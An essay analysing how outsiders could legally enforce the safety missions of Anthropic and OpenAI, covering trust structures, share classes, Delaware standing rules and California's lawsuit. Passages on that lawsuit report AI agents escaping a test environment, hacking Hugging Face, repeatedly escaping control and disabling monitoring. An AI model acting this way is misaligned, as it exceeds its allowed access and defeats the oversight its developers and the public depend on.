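| Gift that passes to another charity | Medium. It lasts while the money or shares remain identifiable | High for the donor, low for the second charity until it sues | Needed, because the nonprofit must accept the gift |
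| Membership in the nonprofit | High if the articles protect it, low if the board can amend it away | Low to hold, high to litigate | Needed |
| Articles naming who may sue | High in the articles, low in the bylaws, doubtful in Delaware | Low to hold, and a court may reimburse a successful suit | Needed, usually from shareholders as well |
| Purpose trust with an enforcer | High if irrevocable | High, because the trust needs permanent funding | Usually needed, unless a shareholder is free to transfer shares to the trust |
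| Statute | Medium to high. It lasts until legislators or voters change it | High to get passed, lower for each suit if the law pays fees or a share of penalties | Not needed |

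## What Anthropic's trust and shareholders can enforce

Anthropic already uses two of these instruments, a purpose trust and a special class of share. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share that elects most of the company's directors, but no outside organisation has a publicly known right to choose a trustee or take the trust to court. An organisation can now try to enforce Anthropic's mission as a shareholder. Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and Delaware lets shareholders with a large enough holding sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public benefit. About $2 million of Anthropic stock is enough to sue, but the suit would probably fail.

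### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed with the federal securities regulator on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. Only Class A and Class N carry a financial stake.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
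| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the board's seats |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that its weight adjusts to keep the founders at 50.1 percent of the votes however many shares the company issues. If the Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. A safety organisation's board candidate would lose if the Class F votes were cast against them, even if every other shareholder supported them.

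Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control that share alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides. If they cannot agree, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors could settle a question that divides the founders. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.

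The founders also have a large financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, including some stock options. Each holding is worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, so the trust's independence from that money is important to the design.

### How the seven directors reach the board

Before the listing, different groups of shareholders filled different seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, traced how all seven were filled as of early October. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and, as loops inferred by elimination,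 Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The new structure keeps the trust's four seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Shareholders now elect the other three directors in a general vote, which Founder LLC can decide, so investors can no longer fill a seat without the founders' support.

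The trust's fourth seat, which would give it a majority, is in some doubt. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. The prospectus cover says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, a word that allows for exceptions. The prospectus also describes those directors as a majority of the authorised seats, and an authorised seat may be empty. While the fourth seat was vacant, the board had three trust directors and three others, and the September 2026 charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trust therefore had the power to form a majority but lacked one at board meetings.

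An unpublished voting agreement may also limit the trust's choice of directors. In the September charter, loops found signs that the trust was a party to such an agreement, and thought it might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. On this evidence, the trust controls three seats more firmly than the fourth.

Even with four loyal directors, the trust would have only indirect power. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and under the prospectus it has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote against management or replace them with directors who would. The September charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently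 capable model to someone else. That warning could give the trustees time to act, but a rule about transfers might not cover an ordinary product release.

### Who can change or overrule the trust

Anthropic's earlier charter let shareholders change the trust's powers. Longterm Wiki, whose entry relies on an automated reading of the charter, lists two ways to do this from November 2025. One required 75 percent of the voting common stock held by the founders, and the other 85 percent of the company's voting power.

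By September 2026 these routes were no longer in the charter, according to loops. The company could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust consented and large majorities in several other classes approved. loops assumed that the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, still gave shareholders some way to dissolve the trust.

The listing changed the rules again. thezvi concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits the purpose of the Class E shares, which Popular AI says carry votes on specified protections. thezvi adds that employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The prospectus's cover confirms that Class E shares carry votes on limited matters, but it does not list those matters or specify the majority required. Most likely, the founders can remove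 the trust's powers only with enough employee support.

If that is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat the trust through a formal vote, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did during the crisis of November 2023. Employees who have pledged shares to charity may be more cautious than those who plan to keep the proceeds, although the charities would also receive more if the share price rose.

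The board offers some protection against shareholders overriding the trust. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, directors must approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, so the trust's directors could refuse to propose one that weakened the trust. This protection would not apply if the charter or the trust agreement let shareholders override the trust without the board's approval.

The same procedure protects Anthropic's status as a PBC. Since 2020, Delaware has let a PBC abandon its public purpose through an ordinary charter amendment, which needs board approval and a majority of shareholder votes unless the charter requires more. The founders' share alone provides that majority. On a full board, they would still need the vote of at least one of the trust's directors, as well as any class votes the charter requires. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries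 a Reuters report on the filing, says that the directors would remain bound by the public-benefit provisions even if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

### The trustees, and who can take them to court

Anthropic announced five trustees in 2023, all of whom worked for outside organisations. Paul Christiano ran a non-profit that researched AI alignment, and Neil "Buddy" Shah ran a global health charity. But trustees serve as individuals, for one-year terms, and the remaining trustees elect new ones. When Christiano left for a government post in 2024, his old organisation therefore had no right to name his successor.

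Shah now chairs the trust, according to The Standard. Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, who led a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. The trust is meant to have five members with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in Anthropic. thezvi thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". An outside safety organisation could suggest a candidate, but nothing Anthropic has published requires the trustees to consider one. loops notes that the unpublished trust agreement may contain further rules on how they choose.

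Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough percentage of its equity for long enough. Anthropic did not publish the required percentage or period. It is unclear whether these terms remained in place after the changes made for the listing.

Neither the company's power to enforce the trust nor that of its shareholders would be much use to a safety organisation. The company acts through its board, so directors whom the trust can remove would have to decide to sue the trust. Shareholders with a large enough stake would mostly be founders, employees and big investors. A safety organisation with $2 million of stock would own about 0.0002% of Anthropic, which is unlikely to count as a "sufficient" percentage. Even if it did, the organisation would have to prove that the trustees had broken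 the terms of the trust, rather than that Anthropic had released an unsafe model.

### What Delaware requires of the directors

Shareholders have a more direct claim against the directors. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit, but it doesn't rank them. Anthropic's charter defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit".

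The statute also protects directors who get the balance wrong. A director satisfies her duty if she informs herself and has no conflict of interest, unless her decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A judge would not find a breach just because a safer choice was available, even if most sensible people would have preferred it.

Suppose Anthropic's directors read a report warning that a new model might help criminals attack computer networks. They question the researchers, hear that a competitor will release a similar model within weeks, and approve the release with extra monitoring. A safety organisation might think the decision reckless. The directors could reply that they had considered the danger, and that Anthropic needed revenue to meet its commitments to buy and lease computing power and other goods, which The Tech Portal, citing the company's filing,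 puts at about $895 billion. A judge would probably accept that the directors had balanced the danger against the company's need for revenue.

Under Section 365, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. Dario Amodei could therefore vote to release a model that raised the value of his $20 billion holding and still count as disinterested. He would lose that protection if he had a separate interest, such as a private stake in a supplier that would profit from the release.

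The same rule protects a cautious board. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities in order to serve its public purpose, even if this hurts the share price in the near term. A court would apply the same test, which is generous to the board, whether an investor sued over a six-month delay or a safety organisation sued over a hasty release.

### The price of standing

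Under section 367 of the statute, plaintiffs can bring such a case only if they own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares when they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, they need only 2 percent of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

The listing therefore made an enormous difference at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering at $83 a share. The Tech Portal puts the value of all outstanding shares at that price at about $1.1 trillion, which implies roughly 13.25 billion shares. Two percent would be about 265 million shares, costing $22 billion. Even Dario Amodei's holding of 245 million would have fallen short. The $2 million test requires only 24,097 shares:

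$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, rounded up to 24,097.

The smaller amount applies, so a shareholder needs a stake only about one eleven-thousandth as large as the percentage test alone would require for standing. Fewer shares are needed when the share price is higher. At $111.50, the stock's opening price on its first day, 17,938 shares would have been enough.

Because the law measures the value of the stock on the day the plaintiffs file, an organisation needs to hold more than the minimum in case the price falls. If it had bought 17,938 shares at $111.50 and the price had fallen back to $83, its holding would have been worth about $1.49 million, too little to sue. Several organisations could share the cost. For example, twenty groups with $100,000 of stock each would meet the test together, as long as the price did not fall.

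None of this money goes to Anthropic or its lawyers, and an organisation can sell the shares when the case ends. But it must be able to keep $2 million in a single volatile stock, perhaps for years, and pay for the litigation as well. The release it was trying to stop might also raise the value of its shares. The shareholding would give the organisation standing to sue, but not the financial incentive to enforce safety that Tallarita thought outsiders needed.

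### Why a plaintiff with enough shares may still lose

A derivative plaintiff must have held stock when the disputed conduct took place, so an organisation must buy shares before it knows what it will sue about. If Anthropic's board approved a release in March and a safety group bought shares in April, the group could not bring a derivative suit over the approval. Section 367 also covers suits that shareholders bring for themselves, but a claim that directors neglected the company's public purpose would probably be derivative, because it is hard to show that the neglect harmed one shareholder in particular.

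A derivative plaintiff must also ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be pointless. The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test for skipping the request in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). The plaintiff must show that at least half of the directors could not judge the request impartially because they gained personally from the conduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or depend on someone who gained from it or faces such liability.

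The plaintiff would have to disqualify four directors on a full board of seven, or three of six if one of the trust's seats were empty. On a full board, even if she could disqualify the two Amodeis and the third director whom general shareholders elect, she would still need one of the trust's four. Anthropic designed the trust to choose people without a financial interest in the company, the people a judge is most likely to consider impartial. The trust's independence may protect the mission in board decisions, but it also makes it harder for a shareholder to enforce the mission in court.

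Shareholders may also have difficulty getting evidence. Anyone with even a single share can ask to inspect corporate records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, but amendments passed in 2025 limit most requests to formal records, including board minutes and the papers that directors received. A safety organisation could learn whether the board saw a test report, but it would have much more trouble getting the researchers' emails or a report that management never sent to the board. A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company writes that report itself, and the statute does not require an outside auditor, though the charter can.

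Delaware law allows a company's charter to require that shareholders bring claims about the company's internal affairs in Delaware's courts, but forbids it from making a losing shareholder pay the company's legal fees. An organisation should check Anthropic's charter for a clause on where to sue, and for any other conditions on shareholder suits, before it buys shares.

A plaintiff who overcame all these obstacles and proved a breach might still get little. A judge could order the directors to consider the risks properly, but they could then approve the same release and keep better records of their reasoning. In an extreme case the judge could block a release, but the model might already be in use by then. Damages would go to Anthropic, and a charter may excuse directors from paying them for carelessness. According to Not for Private Gain, there was no known reported case as of May 2025,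 so a court may never have ordered any of these remedies.

### Claims that do not depend on the balancing duty

A safety organisation might do better with an older duty that applies to every Delaware corporation. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream company whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the complaint suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business. The court treated a complete failure to set up such a system as bad faith, to which courts' usual deference to business decisions does not apply.

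A similar claim against Anthropic would concern the failure to monitor, not the balance between safety and profit, so the $2 million minimum should not apply. One share bought before the failure could be enough. The plaintiff would still face the rule on asking the board first, and she would need facts much worse than a disputed release, such as directors who never asked for safety results or ignored repeated warnings. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard reported in October that its members were Narasimhan and Liddell. If the committee meets and reads what it receives, a claim like the one against Blue Bell would probably fail.

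Public promises add little to what shareholders can enforce. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not say what would count as confidence or who would judge it, and in February Anthropic had already loosened an earlier pledge to pause. A shareholder could cite his words as evidence of what the directors knew they ought to consider, but could not enforce them as a contract.

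Federal securities law lets investors sue over false statements that misled them, but they normally have to show that the falsehood was material and that they lost money when the truth came out. A safety organisation whose shares rose after a dangerous release would have no loss to claim. If an accident revealed that Anthropic had lied about its tests and the share price collapsed, investors could recover money, but the suit would come after the harm.

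Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. That allegation does not depend on how Anthropic's directors balanced competing interests. In a federal court, however, the groups would still need a concrete injury of their own, and fear of catastrophe would not count as one, even if they bought Anthropic's stock.

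## What state officials secured from OpenAI and how they have enforced it

OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on an exchange, so a safety organisation cannot gain the right to sue by buying $2 million of them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, have the clearest power of any outsiders to hold OpenAI to its mission. In October 2025 they let the company restructure in return for 20 commitments. Just over a year later Bonta sued it for endangering the public, under laws that apply to any business.

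### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

The restructuring produced a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a linked public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the foundation would hold about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, with the rest held by Microsoft, employees and other investors. The old cap on investors' returns no longer applies.

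The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and a power to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice does not describe the removal power as "sole", so other shareholders might also be able to dismiss a director, though they could not choose the replacement.

The company needs the foundation's written approval for certain large changes, such as adopting a new mission, selling material assets or creating another class of stock that votes on directors. The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. Three weeks is enough time for a prepared office to ask a judge for an injunction. The commitments do not require similar notice before the company releases a model.

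### What the company owes on safety

OpenAI's directors balance profit against the public benefit on most matters, as Anthropic's do. But on safety and security issues, the company's charter must require directors to consider "only the Mission", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", under the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI.

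Suppose better monitoring would delay a release by six weeks and cost the company $500 million in sales. If the decision counts as a safety issue, OpenAI's directors could not weigh the lost sales against the added safety, whereas Anthropic's directors could.

The memorandum treats every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee's members as a safety issue, so the rule covers whatever the committee takes up. It is unclear what else the rule covers. Not for Private Gain (2026), in a September review of OpenAI's compliance, complained that the company had never publicly explained what it counts as a safety issue. The budget for monitoring tests or a contract with the Pentagon could count as ordinary business instead.

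The committee belongs to the foundation's board. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and it can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee can do so even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. He may attend the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive. OpenAI also agreed that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director would serve only on the foundation's board.

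The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, and give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Leaders of both organisations must meet the attorneys general regularly. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties to each organisation.

### Who can enforce the terms

Some of OpenAI's commitments are only promises to state officials, while others are also part of the company's charter or of a contract between the company and the foundation.

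| Term | Who can enforce it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors | The foundation, and the attorneys general | Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |
| The duty to consider only the mission on safety | The attorneys general, the foundation, and perhaps other shareholders through a derivative suit | Other shareholders usually gain when the company puts profit first |
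| The committee's power to halt a release | The foundation under its contract with the company, and the attorneys general | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The second foundation-only director, the annual report, and free staff and resources | The attorneys general | They may decide that a breach is not worth a dispute |
| The foundation directors' duty to the mission | The attorneys general, and perhaps a fellow director | Delaware courts have not settled whether a nonprofit's director can sue |

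If the company ignored an order from the committee, the foundation could sue the company or dismiss its whole board. But everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board, so the foundation's directors would have to sue a company they help to run or dismiss themselves. Kolter could object, but he has only one vote, and his right to sue alone under Delaware law is as doubtful as any nominee's.

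Other shareholders would need an expensive stake to bring a derivative suit. A 26 percent stake worth $130 billion implies that the company was worth $500 billion in October 2025. Delaware requires shareholders to own at least 2 percent of an unlisted PBC to sue over its balancing duty, which would have cost $10 billion. A judge might decide that this minimum does not apply to the safety duty, because that duty forbids balancing. Not for Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If it lists on a national exchange, $2 million of stock would also meet the minimum.

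No outside organisation has an express right to enforce these terms. Not for Private Gain lists 20 commitments, none of which gives an outside organisation a right to sue, and describes most of the remaining provisions as standard contractual terms. An organisation that sued as a third-party beneficiary of the California memorandum would probably lose, and it would need Bonta's permission to become a relator.

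Another provision lets the attorney general hire experts at the foundation's expense, which could give an outside organisation a smaller role. A safety group with experience of testing models could examine the company's records for him, partly addressing Tallarita's complaint that such offices lack staff. He would still decide what to ask and whether to act on the answers.

### OpenAI's defence and the critics' case

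OpenAI defended its plans to Bonta in May 2025, five months before the final terms, in a reply to the California coalition's petition. It denied that it had breached a charitable trust or endangered the nonprofit's tax exemption, argued that the sweeping remedies the petitioners wanted had no basis, and said that their positions echoed those of its competitors. OpenAI was responding to claims of past wrongdoing and did not address who would enforce the mission once the nonprofit shared the company with ordinary investors.

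Jennings made the stronger case for the final terms. Her office hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. She said the commitments would put the safety mission ahead of investors' returns, keep the foundation in control, and give it a fair allocation of shares.

Not for Private Gain called the restructuring "a major loss for the public". The mission now has legal priority over profit only on safety and security, whereas it previously had priority in every decision. Instead of full management control, the nonprofit has power over directors, approval rights over certain decisions and a safety committee. Route Fifty reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked for details of how it would keep the foundation independent.

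The critics are right that the mission is now protected in fewer areas. But in return the officials obtained a promise that a named committee can halt releases, which is easier to check than a general commitment to put the mission before profit. *Not for Private Gain* itself describes the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety questions as the most important concession. The value of that duty depends on whether anyone outside the company can find out how the directors apply it.

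### The first year

In September 2026, Not for Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance with all 20 commitments and found it plainly compliant on only five, such as keeping its headquarters in California and its Charter on its website. The group presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three as potentially noncompliant and the other four as partial, uncertain or not yet due. The group campaigned against the restructuring, so its doubts deserve some caution. But the eight presumptions are as informative as the criticisms, because they show that even a determined outside group with lawyers could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping many of its promises.

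The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that the committee's requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

This shows that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. However, Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or over what concerns. The public learned of the two delays because a private plaintiff had brought OpenAI to trial, not from the company's reporting or the attorneys general.

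The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not for Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Its known hires worked on grants and general operations.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of work in much the same way at the Musk trial, calling the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It makes sense for the company's researchers to do the technical work, but the commitments give the foundation the job of checking it. A few directors without staff can check little beyond what managers choose to show them.

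By September OpenAI had also not named the second director who would sit only on the foundation's board. It had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website. OpenAI had not published its first annual report either. The director was due by late October and the report at about the same time, so the September review came too early to record a breach of either commitment.

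Another campaign, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, had already asked Bonta to intervene. In May 2026, it told him that Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and Sutskever held shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI does business. Its letter, quoted by ArcaMax, called these holdings "evidence of self-dealing" and cited California's rules on how a nonprofit must approve such transactions. The coalition requested a governance review, which would also have covered whether the foundation was keeping to the memorandum, according to the Economic Security Project. If Bonta did not act, the coalition could not take these questions to court itself.

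### California's lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fifteen states then demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

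Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). At the end of the month, he served a subpoena on OpenAI. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models.

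On 16 November he sued the foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first case a state had filed over the cyberattacks.

Bonta's first claim is for unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, he alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that not all of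 these incidents were cyberattacks on other organisations.

The second claim is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. Bonta argues that unsafe training and testing put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that this danger outweighs any social value the tests had.

He wants injunctions that would force OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. He also wants the company to return money it obtained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalty would be:

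80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A penalty of that size would have little effect on a company as large as OpenAI, but the total could be far larger if the judge counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties. The state has also asked for penalties from the foundation, so some of the money could come from charitable assets.

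### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

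OpenAI disputes this account. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* (2026), a Turkish report that draws on the BBC, says the company said it had been transparent with the office and had responded to its requests. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened in a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

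Both sides could be describing the same conduct. OpenAI published an unusual amount about the Hugging Face attack, but Bonta wanted records of every loss of control, including those OpenAI had not chosen to write about. A judge will be able to see the subpoenas and the replies. The state can also use litigation to get more evidence, such as by questioning OpenAI's staff under oath.

Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported similar incidents with their own models, which gives his claim some support. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions that tell the models how to behave, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).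 But if Bonta can prove that OpenAI made false statements about its own safeguards, a widespread weakness would not excuse them.

Later that week Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). His allegations were still untested.

### A suit that does not rest on the mission

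The complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition law and the nuisance law. In the opening nine paragraphs, which summarise his case, Bonta calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and mentions neither its charitable purpose nor the memorandum he had signed a year earlier. Unfair competition includes unlawful practices, so he could still argue that a breach of charity law counts as one, but his main allegations do not depend on that argument.

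There may be good tactical reasons for this choice. To prove deception, the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with what its engineers did, whereas proving that directors broke their duty to consider only the mission would require evidence of what they considered. The unfair competition law also carries civil penalties. A suit over the memorandum might raise awkward questions about how closely Bonta's office had supervised the company since signing it.

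As a result, a judge may decide the case, even in the state's favor, without interpreting the duty to consider only the mission or ruling on whether the foundation supervised the company properly. Bonta's claims would apply equally to a developer with no nonprofit and no public mission.

A private party can sue for unfair competition only if it has lost money or property, and over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury of its own. Hugging Face might meet both tests, but a safety organisation that studies AI risk would normally meet neither.

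Encode's experience shows how little an outside safety organisation can do. Two of its staff signed Not for Private Gain's September review, which questioned whether OpenAI's directors were meeting their safety duty. When Bonta sued two months later, one of them, Nathan Calvin, said the case confirmed dangers that Encode had long warned about. Encode itself had no right to bring the claims Bonta filed or the ones he left out.

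Delaware's position is different because Jennings represents the foundation's beneficiaries, who her office says are "all of humanity", and can act over the foundation's governance wherever the harm occurs. She would be the obvious person to claim that its directors failed to supervise the company. In October 2025 she said that she and Bonta had an "ongoing duty" to hold OpenAI accountable. Mint describes California's suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks, so Jennings had not sued over them before California did.

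### When the state acted

The attorneys general had the most influence before they approved the restructuring, when OpenAI needed their agreement and could not be sure of getting it. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged users' suicidal thoughts and delusions, they told the company that its safety was not good enough. Bonta said he expected a response within days or weeks, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). OpenAI announced parental controls the same week, and the final terms included a commitment to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

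Once the officials had given their approval, they could no longer threaten to withhold it. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states had sued OpenAI by November 2026 over alleged harm from its chatbot. Bonta can also seek penalties under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken that law by releasing a coding model, and the company replied that it was in compliance (Nolan 2026, in Fortune). Bonta's November suit does not name SB 53 on its title page.

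The Hugging Face case followed a similar course. Bonta opened a formal investigation almost two months after the attack and sued about four months after it. That is fast for a state preparing a complex case, but slow compared with the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. A trial could take far longer. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a public nuisance ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes. Local governments started that case in 2000, and it ended in 2019.

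A late lawsuit can still prevent further harm. Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He can ask for a preliminary injunction, which would take effect before a trial. Unlike Musk, he could also demand documents before filing a suit.

California's finances may affect how hard it presses OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The memorandum also requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California. Bonta sued despite these interests, which suggests that the state will not always protect the industry. A future attorney general might weigh them differently, and no outside organisation could take over the case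 if she dropped it.

An outside organisation with its own right to sue could have acted sooner than the state, though probably not before the attack. OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it, and outsiders learned after that. Some OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier, so information from inside the company might have helped. Kolter was entitled to the safety information that the company's directors received, but Not for Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told his committee about the earlier failures. If staff did not report the warning signs to the directors, an outside organisation's nominee with the same access would not have seen them either.

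## Writing a commitment a court can apply in time

Even if an outside organisation had a right to sue and early warning of a problem, it would still need a promise precise enough for a judge to enforce before the harm occurs. Most promises by AI developers are too vague for that, and the developers can usually rewrite the more precise ones themselves.

### What a judge needs

Suppose an organisation asks a judge to stop OpenAI from releasing a model because the release would not "benefit all of humanity". The judge would have to weigh better medical advice against a higher risk of cyberattacks, over an unstated period, for people who disagree about both. OpenAI could call doctors and economists as witnesses, and the organisation could call security experts. The judge would have no standard for choosing between them and would probably leave the decision to the directors.

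A judge can apply a commitment much more easily if it answers five questions:

- What event triggers it?
- What must the developer then do?
- What is the deadline?
- Which record will show whether the developer did it?
- Who at the company must decide or act?

"We will test our models thoroughly" leaves unclear who must do what, and by when. A better version would be: "At least ten days before each release, the head of safety must email the organisation the full results of the tests listed in Schedule A." A judge would need only the release date and the email to find a breach.

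Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to supply this kind of precision themselves when they scored companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had signed eight commitments that gave no way of deciding whether a company had kept them. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company credit only if it had published enough evidence. Companies scored 53 percent on average, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of them may have protected their weights without saying so, but a plaintiff could not tell without access to their records. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

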